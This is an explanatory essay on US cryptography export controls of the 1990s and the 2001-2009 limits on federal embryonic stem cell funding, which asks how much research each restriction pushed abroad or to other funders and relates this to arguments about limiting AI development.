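# Cryptography export controls and stem cell funding limits as cases of displaced research

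## The two restrictions and how displaced research is measured

A common objection to restricting a technology is that the work only moves to other countries or other funders, and the restricting country gives up its lead for nothing. People often cite two American policies as proof. Through the 1990s, the United States limited exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that outsiders cannot read it by trying every key on the computers of the day. From 2001 to 2009, it limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells (hESCs), cells from an early embryo that can develop into any cell type of the body.

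People now make the same objection to limits on artificial intelligence. They argue that if one country or company holds back from building more capable systems, a rival will build them anyway. If they are right, a limit adds little safety and may leave the technology to less careful developers, so it matters whether the two older cases support the claim.

Neither the export controls nor the funding limits banned any research. Americans could write and use even the strongest encryption in 1995, and they could make new embryonic stem cells with private money in 2005. The restrictions were narrower than their reputation suggests, and measuring how much research they displaced requires first knowing what they stopped.

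### Why key length matters

An encryption program scrambles a message using an algorithm, which is a fixed procedure that may be public, and a key, which is a secret number. Someone without the key can still unscramble the message by trying every possible key until one works, which is called a brute-force search. A key of n bits, each either 0 or 1, has 2^n possible values, so every extra bit doubles the number of keys to try.

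In January 1997 such a search broke a 40-bit key in 3.5 hours, according to *Encryption Technology*, an overview by the US Congressional Research Service. At that speed, breaking longer keys would take the following times.

| Key length | Possible keys | Search time at the speed of January 1997 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 bits | about 1.1 trillion | 3.5 hours |
| 56 bits | about 72,000 trillion | about 26 years |
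| 128 bits | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^23 years |

The 56-bit figure comes from 16 extra doublings: 2^16 is 65,536, and 65,536 times 3.5 hours is about 26 years. Going from 56 to 128 bits adds another 72 doublings. (These are rough numbers. A lucky search ends early, and a searcher can always buy more machines.)

In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, showed that more computing power was enough to break a 56-bit key, at a cost of less than $250,000. The Congressional Research Service reported in January 2001 that nobody had publicly broken 128-bit encryption. A machine a million times faster than the one in the table would still need about 10^17 years to do it.

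All these lengths are for keys that the sender and receiver share. Public-key systems, in which one key of each pair is public, need much longer keys for the same strength, so a 512-bit public key is not stronger than a 128-bit shared key.

The US government's 1977 standard for civilian use, the Data Encryption Standard, had a 56-bit key. IBM's original design had 128 bits, according to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a study by the National Research Council, which advises the government. Officials later set the general limit for exports at 40 bits. That was 16 bits shorter than the key the government recommended to businesses at home, and each bit removed halves the number of possible keys.

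### The export rules up to January 2000

US export law at first treated encryption as a weapon. The State Department's munitions list covered "cryptographic systems, equipment, assemblies, modules, integrated circuits, components or software" that could keep information secret, and a company needed the department's licence to export any of it. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, advised on licensing decisions.

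Until 1983 every export needed its own licence. Officials then relaxed the rules for one category after another, as the National Research Council describes. Products that only checked a user's identity or detected tampering moved to the control of the Commerce Department, which handled civilian goods with military uses and was much easier to deal with. Banks could buy encryption of any strength for money transactions, and American companies could generally get strong encryption for their own offices abroad.

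The most important exception for ordinary software came in 1992, when an agreement with the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, allowed mass-market programs to go through the Commerce Department if they used the RC2 or RC4 cipher with a 40-bit key. Companies could therefore sell deliberately weakened versions of their products abroad, and people came to call the weaker encryption export-grade encryption.

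The rules for deciding an export application depended on which department handled it. The Commerce Department had to decide within 120 days, and the law required it to consider whether foreign companies already sold an equivalent product. The State Department had no deadline and could ignore foreign sellers. American export law therefore already recognized the argument that a control is pointless once the product is available abroad, but officials deciding about encryption did not have to consider it.

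That stayed true after the Commerce Department took over encryption controls. Vice President Al Gore announced the new policy on 1 October 1996, President Clinton signed the executive order on 15 November, and on 30 December the department published rules that moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to its own control. But under Clinton's order, the foreign-availability test did not apply to these products, on the ground that their export could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" elsewhere. The passage appears in *Encryption*, an account by the Bureau of Export Administration, the Commerce office that issued the licences.

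Under the new rules, companies could export 56-bit products for two years, but only if they filed a plan to build in key recovery, a spare key that the authorities could obtain. Products that already had key recovery could be exported with keys of any length.

The 1996 rules also forbade Americans to help foreigners develop or manufacture encryption abroad without a licence, and counted training as help. This may be the most important clause for the question of displacement, because it meant a company could not lawfully avoid the export limit by hiring programmers in another country and teaching them what its American programmers knew.

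In September 1998 Gore announced that companies would no longer have to promise key recovery in order to export 56-bit products. After a single review, these products could be exported to every country except seven that the United States listed as supporters of terrorism. The rules followed on 31 December and allowed longer keys for insurers, health organisations, online merchants and the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had broken a 56-bit key that summer, so the new general limit was out of date before it took effect.

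The rules of 14 January 2000 ended the general limit on key length. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* reports that companies could export encryption of any key length to private users outside the seven countries after a technical review, and could also sell retail products to governments outside those countries. Some reporting requirements remained.

Throughout this period, Americans could make, buy, import and use encryption of any strength at home. In September 1997, FBI director Louis Freeh asked Congress to limit domestic products too, but Congress never passed such limits. The export rules still affected people and companies inside the United States. Describing encryption software to a foreigner could count as an export, even at a conference in the United States (courts later disagreed over whether source code is protected speech). Most companies also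 did not want to build a weaker version of their products for foreign buyers, so the export limit shaped what was sold to Americans. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Clinton administration deliberately used export controls to influence a domestic market that it had chosen not to regulate directly.

The cryptography export controls mainly restricted the sale of products and the sharing of know-how. They affected research only indirectly, so they are an imperfect precedent for a rule that stops people from doing research.

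### Stem cell lines and the rules on federal money

The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) on the stem cell policy defines a stem cell line as a mass of cells that descend from one original and share its genetic make-up. To start an hESC line, a scientist takes the inner cells of an embryo about a week old, usually one left over from fertility treatment, and grows them in a dish. Under the right conditions the cells divide indefinitely, so the laboratory can split off batches and send them to colleagues for years.

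Making a new embryonic stem cell line, called derivation, destroys an embryo, but working with an existing line destroys no more embryos. One derivation can supply many experiments in many places. Nearly every American rule on the subject is based on the distinction between deriving lines and using them.

The oldest of the stem cell funding rules is the Dickey-Wicker amendment, which Congress attached in 1995 to the health budget for the following year and has renewed annually since. It bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for "research in which a human embryo or embryos are destroyed, discarded" or put at serious risk. *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004), a report by President George W. Bush's advisory body, the President's Council on Bioethics, prints the full text and stresses that the amendment restricts only federal funding and leaves private work legal.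 This allowed James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin to isolate the first human embryonic stem cells (hESCs) in 1998 with private money, much of it from the biotechnology company Geron.

Thomson's result raised a question that Congress had not considered, which was whether a federal grant could pay for experiments on a cell line that a private laboratory had derived. In 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, concluded that it could, because "such cells are not a human embryo within the statutory definition", as The New Atlantis' *Stem Cell Research Funding* quotes the memo. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, had meanwhile put a moratorium on such work that January.

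The NIH lifted the moratorium on 25 August 2000, when its *National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Research Using Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (2000) took effect. The guidelines, which the President's Council on Bioethics reprints, allowed federal funding for research on lines that others had derived without federal funds. The embryos had to be frozen ones that fertility patients no longer needed, and the patients had to have given informed consent and received no payment. Deriving lines from embryos remained ineligible for funding. The guidelines set no cut-off date, so lines derived after 2000 could also qualify.

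No scientist received a grant under these guidelines. The NIH had asked for proposals and planned to judge them in March 2001, but the Bush administration, which took office that January, put the process on hold while it reviewed the policy.

On 9 August 2001, Bush announced on television that federal money could go only to research on existing stem cell lines, "where the life and death decision has already been made". *Address to the Nation on Stem Cell Research* (Bush, 2001) put the number of existing lines at more than 60. Only 21 ever became available for federally funded work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research*.

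The NIH's *Notice of Criteria for Federal Funding of Research* (2001) required the derivation to have begun before the speech at 9 p.m. Eastern time. It kept the previous year's conditions about surplus embryos, consent and payment. On 7 November, the day it issued the notice, the NIH also withdrew the parts of the 2000 guidelines that dealt with cells from embryos (NIH, 2001).

President Barack Obama revoked the policy on 9 March 2009, and new NIH guidelines in July of that year again opened federal money to lines of any date that met ethical conditions. A lawsuit briefly halted the funding in August and September 2010, after which an appeals court let it continue. Obama's order left the Dickey-Wicker amendment alone, since only Congress can drop it, and federal money still cannot pay for derivation. (The rules may be about to move again. In January 2026 NIH (2026) stopped approving new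 lines while it studies whether research still needs them, though scientists may go on using the 503 lines already on its list.)

Between 2001 and 2009 a scientist could therefore derive new lines and experiment on them freely, as long as the money came from a company, a charity or a state government. Several states set up funding programmes. But a scientist who held federal grants and also wanted to work on ineligible lines had to keep the two kinds of work physically and organisationally separate, which often meant building and equipping a second laboratory that largely duplicated the first.

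### A restriction compared with what?

Before August 2001 the federal government had never paid for an hESC experiment. It spent about $24 million on them in 2005 and $88 million in the 2008 budget year, according to *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), a study by the economists Furman, Murray and Stern of how the policy affected American science. Compared with what came before it, the Bush policy was an expansion of federal funding.

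The 2001 policy was a restriction only compared with what the guidelines of August 2000 had led scientists to expect. Under those guidelines, an American scientist could have applied for a federal grant to study a stem cell line that a private laboratory derived in 2002, but the 2001 policy ruled this out. Both sets of rules allowed grants for a line derived in 1998. The loss is therefore the federally funded work that scientists would have done on lines derived after 9 August 2001, plus any work that never started because the older lines were not good enough for it.

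The apparent size of that loss depends on what the federal government would otherwise have done. Had Al Gore won the extremely close 2000 presidential election, the 2000 guidelines would probably have taken effect. But some opponents of embryo research attacked Bush for allowing any funding, and if the realistic alternative to his compromise was no federal money, the policy increased American hESC research. Furman and colleagues concede that one can see the policy either as targeted funding or as a restriction relative to the rest of the world. They take the second view and expect American work to fall behind, partly because the months of uncertainty after the election had already disrupted scientists' plans.

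That seems the better reading for measuring displacement, because scientists plan around what they expect, and in late 2000 the NIH was asking them for proposals. On this reading, every estimate of the research lost to the policy is a shortfall against a forecast, because the policy took away no existing grants.

The baseline also separates the effects of the Dickey-Wicker amendment from those of the 2001 policy, two rules that people who cite "the Bush ban" tend to conflate. The amendment barred federal funding for derivation under Clinton, Bush and Obama. If foreign laboratories derived lines with their governments' support while American ones could not, the amendment was the cause. The 2001 policy contributed only indirectly, by making new lines useless to anyone who depended on federal grants.

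### What counts as displacement

Displaced research is work that moves to another place, other people, or other funders because a restriction stopped or hindered it where it was. It is hard to measure because this requires showing that the restriction caused the move. Foreign work that would have happened anyway does not count, however much of it there is.

People usually picture displaced research as relocation, such as a scientist closing a laboratory in California and opening one in Singapore. Relocation is also the easiest form to document, because the scientist can be identified and asked why they left. Work can also move abroad without anyone relocating. A foreign company may start selling software with 128-bit encryption because its American competitors can offer foreign customers only 40-bit encryption. Its programmers are new entrants who never lived in the United States. The American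 ban on technical assistance was aimed at this kind of growth, or at least at Americans who might speed it up.

A change of funder need not involve anyone abroad. When a foundation funds an experiment that the NIH would otherwise have funded, the work may stay in the same building, though on a different floor because of the separation rule. Only the stem cell policy directly invited this response, because it restricted the source of funding, whereas the encryption controls applied to a product regardless of who had financed it.

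A change of method fits the idea of displaced research least well, because people keep the goal and drop only the restricted way of reaching it. In 2007 Shinya Yamanaka's group in Kyoto and a second group in Wisconsin reprogrammed human skin cells to behave much like embryonic stem cells, without using an embryo. It is doubtful that the American funding policy had much to do with this, since Yamanaka had already done it with mouse cells in Japan. Even if it did, someone who objects to destroying embryos would see a shift to skin cells as the policy working. The key-recovery terms of 1996 likewise openly encouraged people to build encryption in a different way. Because changes of method may be what the rule-maker wanted, they should be counted separately from work that escaped the rule.

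Real cases mix these forms. After 2001, an American scientist could work with a partner in a country with looser rules, with the partner handling the new stem cell lines and the American laboratory doing complementary work. Only part of such a project has moved abroad, so anyone counting papers by country has to decide how to classify it.

### The displacement rate

The claim that restriction only moves the work is a claim about a ratio, the displacement rate:

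> displacement rate = (work elsewhere with the rule − work elsewhere without it) ÷ (work at home without the rule − work at home with it)

The measure divides the extra work done elsewhere because of the rule by the work the rule prevented at home, where it applied. For the stem cell policy, "at home" must mean federally funded work, and "elsewhere" must include American laboratories with private or state money. Otherwise the measure would miss research that moved from federal funding to another American funder.

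Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rule prevents 100 units of work at home, and 60 units appear abroad after the rule comes in. Suppose also that 40 of those 60 units would have appeared anyway, because foreigners were entering the field for their own reasons. The extra work abroad is then 60 − 40 = 20 units, so the displacement rate is 20 ÷ 100, or 20%, and the world has 80 fewer units than it would have had without the rule. Counting all 60 units as displaced would give a rate of 60%, which is three times the correct figure.

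A restriction that "only moves the work" has a rate of about 100%. The rate can be higher if the restriction provokes foreign governments into spending more than is needed to replace the lost work. It can also be negative, because science builds on other people's results and materials. If American laboratories stop making and distributing new stem cell lines, foreign laboratories that would have used them may do less as well.

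A count of foreign work cannot give the rate on its own, because the rate also depends on how much foreign work would have happened without the rule. In the example, with the 60 units and the 100 held fixed, the rate is 60% if none of the foreign work would have happened anyway, zero if all of it would have, and minus 20% if foreigners would have produced 80 units without the rule.

In both historical cases, the foreign work might have happened even without the restriction. According to the White House, about a dozen laboratories in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Sweden were using the existing hESC lines on the day Bush announced his policy. Because foreign groups were already in the field, a 2004 paper from one of them is weak evidence that the policy moved research abroad.

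The Bureau of Export Administration observed that markets for specialised security products tended to be national, because countries had their own regulations on export and use. Some foreign encryption producers would therefore have stayed in business whatever the Americans did. The bureau ran the controls and had an interest in playing down their side effects, but it also reported that some foreign sellers used the American export rules as a selling point, which looks like displacement. Any list of foreign encryption products will include both kinds of company without distinguishing between them.

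The denominator of the ratio is no easier to measure, because prevented work leaves few records. In the 1998 budget year the bureau received 1,753 applications to export encryption. It approved 1,575, worth about $2 billion, and returned 165 without a decision. It denied 13, worth about $2 million, or a tenth of one per cent of the value approved. The denials show how few companies misjudged the rules rather than how much trade the controls prevented, because a company that expected a refusal had little reason to apply, or to build the product at all. Much of what the bureau approved may also have been weaker than what the company would have liked to sell.

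The displacement rate also depends on when it is measured. If work takes five years to reappear abroad, the rate may be near zero in the second year and near 100% in the tenth. After talking to senior officials, the National Research Council's committee concluded that one main purpose of the encryption controls was to delay the spread of strong encryption. Intelligence officials accepted that their ability to read foreign messages would shrink in the long run whatever they did. The controls could therefore have achieved the delay these officials wanted even if the displacement rate eventually reached 100%. Critics who cite strong foreign encryption in 1999 as proof that the policy failed are judging it by a standard that officials had not set.

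Nobody can observe what would have happened without the rule, so researchers can at best find a close comparison. Furman and colleagues use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in a similar unaffected one. They trace later papers that cite the founding work on hESCs, separate American authors from foreign ones, and do the same for RNA interference (RNAi), a branch of genetics that took off at the same time and that the policy did not affect. If the American position slips in hESC research after 2001 but holds steady in RNAi, the policy is a more likely cause than a general shift of science away from the United States. The comparison depends on the assumption that the two fields would otherwise have developed alike.

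Even a good comparison of this kind mostly helps estimate the denominator of the ratio. It uses foreign work as the baseline for measuring the American shortfall, so it cannot also show how much foreign work grew. Furman and colleagues say their data do not let them identify the American policy's effect on hESC output in individual countries such as Britain or Israel.

The effect of the encryption controls is even harder to measure. The controls began when there was hardly any commercial market for encryption, so there is no earlier period to compare with, and no obvious similar industry developed at the same time without controls. There is, however, evidence from a number of well-documented projects whose programmers can explain why they worked where they did.

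## How encryption software came to be written outside the United States

According to project histories, finished American code got out of the country despite the export controls, foreigners wrote their own encryption programs, and some American companies bought or built products overseas. Very few programmers seem to have emigrated. The popular version of this history goes further and says the controls drove encryption research itself out of the country. Computerwoche, a German computing magazine, looked back on the 1990s and claimed that "a significant chunk of state-of-the-art encryption research and development" had left for Finland, Russia, Ireland, Australia and India, but it gave no figures.

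### American code that left as a book

Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email, is the best-known American encryption product that spread abroad despite the controls. Phil Zimmermann wrote it with no previous experience in the field and gave it keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies circulated on the Internet, and a federal grand jury in San Jose investigated for more than a year before dropping the case without giving a reason, as Diffie and Landau (2000) recount in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*.

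Diffie and Landau suspect that a book influenced the decision. MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the text that programmers write, in a typeface that a scanner could easily read. Anyone with the source code can produce a working program. US rules controlled encryption source code on a disk or a website but exempted printed matter, and the government never tried to stop the book.

The MIT Press volume soon reached Germany, where Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, scanned it in 1995 to rebuild PGP 2.6.1. According to the foreword, the State Department had not cleared the book for export, but Hortmann (1995) wrote in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that international distributors ignored this warning.

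By 1997 this had become routine. In June, Zimmermann's company printed the source code of PGP 5.0 before it released the program. The printed version filled 12 volumes and 6,000 pages, and a group of activists around Ståle Schumacher took it to Norway, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. The group asked for proofreaders outside the United States and gave each of them 100 pages, with an error-correcting code for every page so that a computer could help find scanning mistakes. *Re: New PGP signatures* (Green, 1997) passed on the appeal. At that rate the job needed about 60 people. The group had working source code by the middle of August. For version 5.5, Schumacher and one colleague, Teun Nijssen, did all the scanning and proofreading themselves, according to *Surprisingly fast PGP5.5(i) scanning and proofreading* (Camphausen, 1998).

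PGP is much better evidence that the controls failed to keep encryption software in the country than that they moved research abroad. The book defeated the controls if their aim was to keep strong encryption away from foreigners, but the programmers stayed in the United States and kept writing new versions there. The extra work abroad was scanning and checking pages, which took a few weeks and added nothing to the program.

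Network Associates, a large American security company, bought PGP in December 1997. In March 1998 it announced that its Dutch subsidiary would sell a full-strength version of the software made by cnlab Software, a small Swiss company. A source at PGP told McCullagh (1998), in *Crypto By the Book*, that the company had handed out copies of the printed code at a meeting in the United States and had played no direct part in shipping them overseas. The Norwegian group scanned a copy, and cnlab downloaded the result. According to Tech Monitor, Network Associates insisted that it had given cnlab no technical help and did not know how the Swiss had obtained the code.

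William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, said he was disappointed and hinted at an investigation. He also conceded that the company would not technically have broken the rules if it had supplied only published source code, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Network Associates Crafts Overseas Deal to Sell Encryption*. The Swiss work on this version is displacement in the strict sense, since Network Associates would have had no reason to commission it if it could have exported its own program. The work also repackaged an existing product.

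### Programs that foreigners wrote from scratch

The most influential foreign project began in Australia. In 1995 Tim Hudson, who worked for Bond University, had several projects that needed SSL, Netscape's method for encrypting connections between web browsers and websites. Inf's Lair (2017), a programmer's blog, reports that the American export limits hindered him. His colleague Eric Young then wrote a full-strength version, SSLeay, which the two gave away over the Internet. According to Hudson and Young's *SSLeay and SSLapps FAQ* (1998), they worked only from public documentation.

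No American work left the country here, and both programmers were Australians living at home. The controls still seem to have mattered, because they gave Hudson a reason to want a local version and later gave him users. Software developers around the world had noticed that American companies were selling them deliberately weakened security, and they took up SSLeay eagerly, as McLellan (1999) describes in *RSA Down Under*. (McLellan was a consultant to the parent company of RSA Data Security, which later hired both men, so the praise may be generous.)

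Patent law also gave programmers a reason to write a free SSL library outside the United States. SSL relied on RSA, the most widely used public-key system, which RSA Data Security had patented only in the United States. Young could therefore publish an RSA program in Australia without a licence. An American who wanted to give one away would have faced the patent even without export controls. It is hard to say how much patent law and export controls each contributed to SSLeay being written abroad.

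Other foreign work owed even less to American policy. Xuejia Lai and James Massey developed the IDEA cipher, with a 128-bit key, in 1990. A Swiss company owned the rights, and PGP used the cipher. Russia had a cipher with a 256-bit key, and New Zealanders had devised two public-key systems. Wolfe (1998), writing for the Cato Institute, which campaigns for free markets, lists these examples in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products* to argue that the controls were futile. The examples also count against the idea that the controls moved the work, since much of it came from people who were going to do it anyway.

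American export rules were probably not the reason SSH, a program for logging in securely to a distant computer, was written in Finland. Tatu Ylönen wrote it at Helsinki University of Technology in 1995 after an attacker stole passwords from the university's network. GnuPG, a free replacement for PGP, is less clear-cut. Werner Koch started it in Germany in 1997 after hearing the American free-software campaigner Richard Stallman urge Europeans to write such a program, because Americans could not export one. Koch was a German working in Germany, but the export rules were part of the reason he began.

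SSLeay needed new maintainers in 1998, when Young and Hudson decided to join RSA. Mark Cox and Ralf Engelschall, who both worked on the Apache web server, discussed a successor at a conference in San Francisco on 14 October. They released the first version of OpenSSL, which used code from SSLeay, on 23 December and soon merged their effort with those of Ben Laurie and Stephen Henson (OpenSSL, 2018). McLellan noted that Americans could not lawfully join this kind of international development. The project therefore had to do without American programmers, even though it was conceived in California. However, its code was already Australian, and an international group would probably have maintained it anyway.

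### Projects that kept Americans out

Some projects barred Americans from contributing, because a single American contribution could bring a foreign program under American law. Hecker (2000) explains in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* that the US rules covered foreign-made software containing controlled American components. Taylor (1997) asked the Canadian foreign ministry about its rules and reported in *Re: Canadian mirror of cryptlib & SSLeay* that Canada let people export encryption freely but agreed to honour American restrictions on code from the United States.

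FreeS/WAN, which encrypted Internet traffic between computers running the free operating system Linux, took this logic furthest. It refused all code from American citizens and residents, "not even small bug fixes". Americans could report faults on the public mailing list, which the project considered protected speech, but it warned them that private letters to its developers might count as illegal technical assistance (FreeS/WAN's *Cryptography Export Restrictions*). Most of the programming was done in Canada. The founder, John Gilmore, was an American who had also co-founded the Electronic Frontier Foundation. He wanted the program and had others write it abroad because of the rule, which makes this the closest case to pure displacement in the histories. The policy also meant losing fixes that American users could have written, and nobody can measure that loss.

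OpenBSD, another free operating system, was based in Calgary and advertised the fact. Its cryptography page explained why it shipped encryption: "because we can". In October 1999 the page named seven countries where programmers had written the system's encryption components: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Germany, Greece, Norway and Sweden. The list, quoted in *Re: Releases* (Ken, 1999), did not include the United States. According to *Cryptography in OpenBSD* (Keromytis, 1999), everyone who worked on the encryption did so outside countries with restrictive laws.

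According to a message that Hornstein (1999) answers in *Re: Releases*, OpenBSD was based in Canada mainly because its founder, Theo de Raadt, was comfortable in Calgary. Even if the export controls did not determine the project's location, they explain why it recruited its cryptographers outside the United States.

OpenBSD can be roughly compared with two close relatives, FreeBSD and NetBSD. In October 1996, users outside the United States could get OpenBSD with the Data Encryption Standard and the Kerberos login system built in. FreeBSD offered them encryption that was less completely integrated, through a site in South Africa, and NetBSD supplied them with neither component (*Re: Two Copies of Libcrypt?* (1996), a message on a NetBSD mailing list). The three systems shared most of their ancestry, so the differences probably reflect the law more than the programmers' skill. They suggest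 that the controls hindered some projects while others found ways around them. Debian, a volunteer-made version of Linux, took a middle course by keeping its encryption packages in a separate archive on servers outside the United States.

In the best-known episode, Netscape published the source code of its browser on 31 March 1998 under the name Mozilla, without the encryption. A group in Australia had already announced that it would put the encryption back. Glave (1998) reported in *Aussies Out to Give Mozilla Crypto Punch* that its members included Young, Hudson and Farrell McKay, who had earlier written a patch that restored full-strength encryption to Netscape's export browsers. Fifteen hours after the release, the group had a working Linux version called Cryptozilla. Wolfe counts nine Australians and three Britons in the group and treats the episode as proof that export controls "do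 not and cannot work".

The group could work this fast because SSLeay was three years old and needed only to be connected to the browser, and Netscape had already written everything the Australians were replacing. The episode therefore involved very little new work, though it shows that withholding a component is pointless once a free substitute exists. The reason for removing the encryption is less simple than Wolfe implies. Tech Monitor attributed the removal to the export laws, while Glave attributed it to Netscape's licences for RSA's algorithms. Both were real obstacles, and they ended at different times in 2000.

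### American companies that bought or built abroad

A company that broke the ban on technical assistance had more to lose than a group of volunteers, because it had assets and employees in the United States and often had government customers.

C2Net, a small company in California, built its business around this restriction. It sold Stronghold, a web server with strong encryption, worldwide. Its president, Parekh, insisted that the company did not re-export anything, because all development took place outside the United States and foreign customers also bought from outside the country (Parekh (1997), in *Re: SAFE Bill is a Disaster*). Parekh had evidently considered running the company from Anguilla, and wrote that doing so would have meant giving up US citizenship. By 1998 C2Net employed Young and Hudson.

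In May 1997 Sun Microsystems tried something similar on a larger scale, announcing that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Moscow company founded by scientists from the Soviet space programme. Sun owned 10% of Elvis+ and planned to ship the software from distributors in third countries so that it would never be exported from the United States (Bank, *Sun's Selling Of Encryption To Skirt Policy*, 1997). The same day, the industry lobby group CCIA called the deal clear evidence that the government's policy would not work (*Sun's Crypto Deal With Russian Company is Clear Evidence that U.S. Encryption*, 1997). Computerwoche still cites the deal as an example of work going abroad.

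The product was due in August but did not appear. It offered 128-bit keys, but it relied on a protocol that Sun had published two years earlier, and the law firm Steptoe had warned that the government might treat that publication as an export of American technology. The NSA asked for the source code (Steptoe's *Sun's Delivery Of Russian Crypto Is Delayed*). By March 1998, a Commerce Department inquiry had run for nine months. Sun's lawyers had advised that Sun could go ahead without permission, but the company sold a lot of equipment to the government and chose to wait. The executive behind the plan had meanwhile resigned to found a security company in Europe with the head of Elvis+ and much of its programming team (Clark 1998, *Sun Holding Off On Plans to Market Encryption System*).

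The announcement that critics cited as proof of failure led to a long delay for Sun. An inquiry was enough to hold the product back, although by Sun's account it had found no irregularities so far. The Russian programmers took their skills to a new European company that was not Sun's. An American manager went with them, which is one of the few documented cases of a person leaving an American encryption business for a foreign one.

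RSA Data Security chose to negotiate. In early January 1999 it opened an office in Brisbane under Young and Hudson, both to get around the export limits and to secure the two men's services, according to Linux Today's *Wired: Down Under and Out of Reach*. The Commerce Department required that no American technology or personnel contribute to the product. According to McLellan, Young and Hudson spent months proving this to American officials. Young rewrote any part of SSLeay for which he could not document a foreign source. He rewrote the RC4 cipher from conference papers available in technical libraries, and RSA then had to produce its original American code to show that the new version differed. Officials in both countries eventually certified the product as entirely Australian, and Australia licensed its export to most of the world.

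Stewart Baker, a former general counsel of the NSA, compared moving to Australia to escape encryption controls with moving from Minneapolis to Chicago to escape the cold, since Australia was closely aligned with the United States on such matters. RSA still got its licence, but the move required months of work on functions that already existed in Massachusetts and California. A count of programmers' hours would include those months as extra foreign research, so measuring effort abroad can overstate displacement even when the rule plainly caused it.

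RSA and C2Net also depended on foreigners who already knew how to do the work. American staff could not teach them, so a company could go abroad only where people had developed the expertise independently. This helps explain why both companies hired the same two Australians.

### Why free software was hard to control

Most of these programs were open source, meaning that anyone could read, change and redistribute the code. This also mattered legally, because the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which 33 countries coordinated their controls on military and dual-use goods, generally exempted software "in the public domain". In December 1998 its members tightened controls on mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, but the FreeS/WAN project believed the change did not affect freely published software, and understood that the Canadian government agreed.

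Australia's controls covered software on physical media, but successive governments had been unwilling or unable to extend them to Internet downloads. After the Mozilla episode, a defence department official suggested prosecuting Young and Hudson under the Weapons of Mass Destruction Act. McLellan reports that the press ridiculed the idea, and the communications minister described Australia's policy as an opportunity for local companies. A public site at the Australian Defence Force Academy already offered the international version of PGP.

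United States export rules, as Hecker explains, generally exempted publicly available software but not encryption software. They even covered programs that contained no encryption but had connection points where someone could add it. This restriction was somewhat effective for products with secret source code, because outsiders would struggle to build encryption into them, but a foreign programmer could add the connection points to an open-source program.

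Diffie and Landau argue that the controls assumed an identifiable manufacturer who could be held responsible for a finished product. Loose groups of volunteers in many countries did not fit that assumption, and they had no stock to ship or sales to lose. Once one person had put a program on a server outside the United States, others could copy it at almost no cost. McLellan estimated that SSLeay and the programs built on it had reached hundreds or perhaps thousands of sites.

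Because software is easy to copy, displacement is harder to measure. Two people in Brisbane could supply much of the world with an encryption library, so a very small amount of foreign work was enough to undo the restriction's effect on access. We can infer little from this about how much American work the restriction prevented. In laboratory research, or any work in which each result takes about as much effort as the last, so little foreign work would not have had the same effect.

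### The unfinished court cases

The exemption for books looked increasingly odd as scanners improved, and three Americans challenged the rules in court. One of them, Phil Karn, wanted to export a diskette of encryption source code. The State Department refused, although it had allowed the export of a book containing the same code. Karn argued, among other things, that the algorithms were already widely available abroad. A federal court in Washington dismissed the claims and declined to consider that argument because it saw it as a dispute about foreign policy. The court later ordered a hearing on whether the diskette and the printed code differed as ways to produce a working encryption system, according to the Congressional Research Service.

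Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, sued for the right to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm electronically. A federal court in California held that source code was speech and that the licensing rules unconstitutionally restrained it. In May 1999 an appeals court agreed by two votes to one. On 30 September the appeals court withdrew that opinion, which people often cite as the end of the matter, and agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel. The rehearing never took place. After the new export rules of January 2000, the court sent the case back to the original three judges to reconsider, and in February the Commerce Department told Bernstein that the code could go online.

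Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on a website. The Commerce Department required a licence for the programs but not for a textbook chapter that contained encryption code. Junger sued and lost in 1998. In April 2000 an appeals court reversed the decision and held that the First Amendment protects source code, though it left open whether national security could justify regulating it. The appeals court returned the case to the lower court to be examined under the new export rules.

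So no court had given a final judgment on the old controls when the government changed them. The cases probably contributed to the change, since a Supreme Court defeat in Bernstein's case could have ended the government's power over source code. For most of the decade, though, American programmers worked under rules whose legality was unsettled, and FreeS/WAN was not alone in deciding that it was safest to accept no American contributions.

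### Which projects came back

The new rules let Americans publish open-source encryption code as long as they notified the government. Some projects that the controls had kept abroad returned to the United States. Network Associates announced in December 1999, a month before the rules took effect, that it had received a licence to export full-strength PGP directly from the United States. The Dutch and Swiss arrangement had lasted less than two years. Debian later moved its encryption packages into its main archive.

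Mozilla's return is the most informative case because it shows the effects of the export rules and the patent separately. On 11 February 2000, less than a month after the rules changed, Sun and Netscape released source code for the browser's security functions from the United States. They left out the RSA algorithm and other encryption algorithms because RSA Security, by then renamed, still held its patent. The company gave up the patent on 6 September, two weeks before it was due to expire, and shortly afterwards the developers began writing an open-source version of RSA (Hecker (2000), in *Mozilla Crypto FAQ*). The speed of the February release suggests that the export rules had been holding back American work, but the seven-month wait for the rest shows that they were not the only obstacle.

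FreeS/WAN did not return to the United States. The project acknowledged the new rules but found several points unclear, and it kept refusing American code pending clarification. OpenBSD stayed in Canada and continued to invite "non-American" cryptographers to help. OpenSSL remained an international project, and its management committee, which included Tim Hudson, met in Edinburgh in 2018.

If work returns quickly once a rule is relaxed, that is fairly good evidence that the rule had kept it abroad. Work that stays abroad is harder to interpret. OpenBSD might have stayed because the controls had never been the main reason for its location, or because by 2000 its contributors, habits and reputation were tied to being outside the United States. In the second case, a temporary restriction would have had a permanent effect. The project's history is not enough to determine which explanation is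 correct.

SSLeay, Stronghold, Cryptozilla, RSA's Australian product and OpenSSL all depended on code by Eric Young, and Young or Hudson worked on each of them at some point. Counting them as five separate cases of research moving abroad therefore largely counts two people's work several times.

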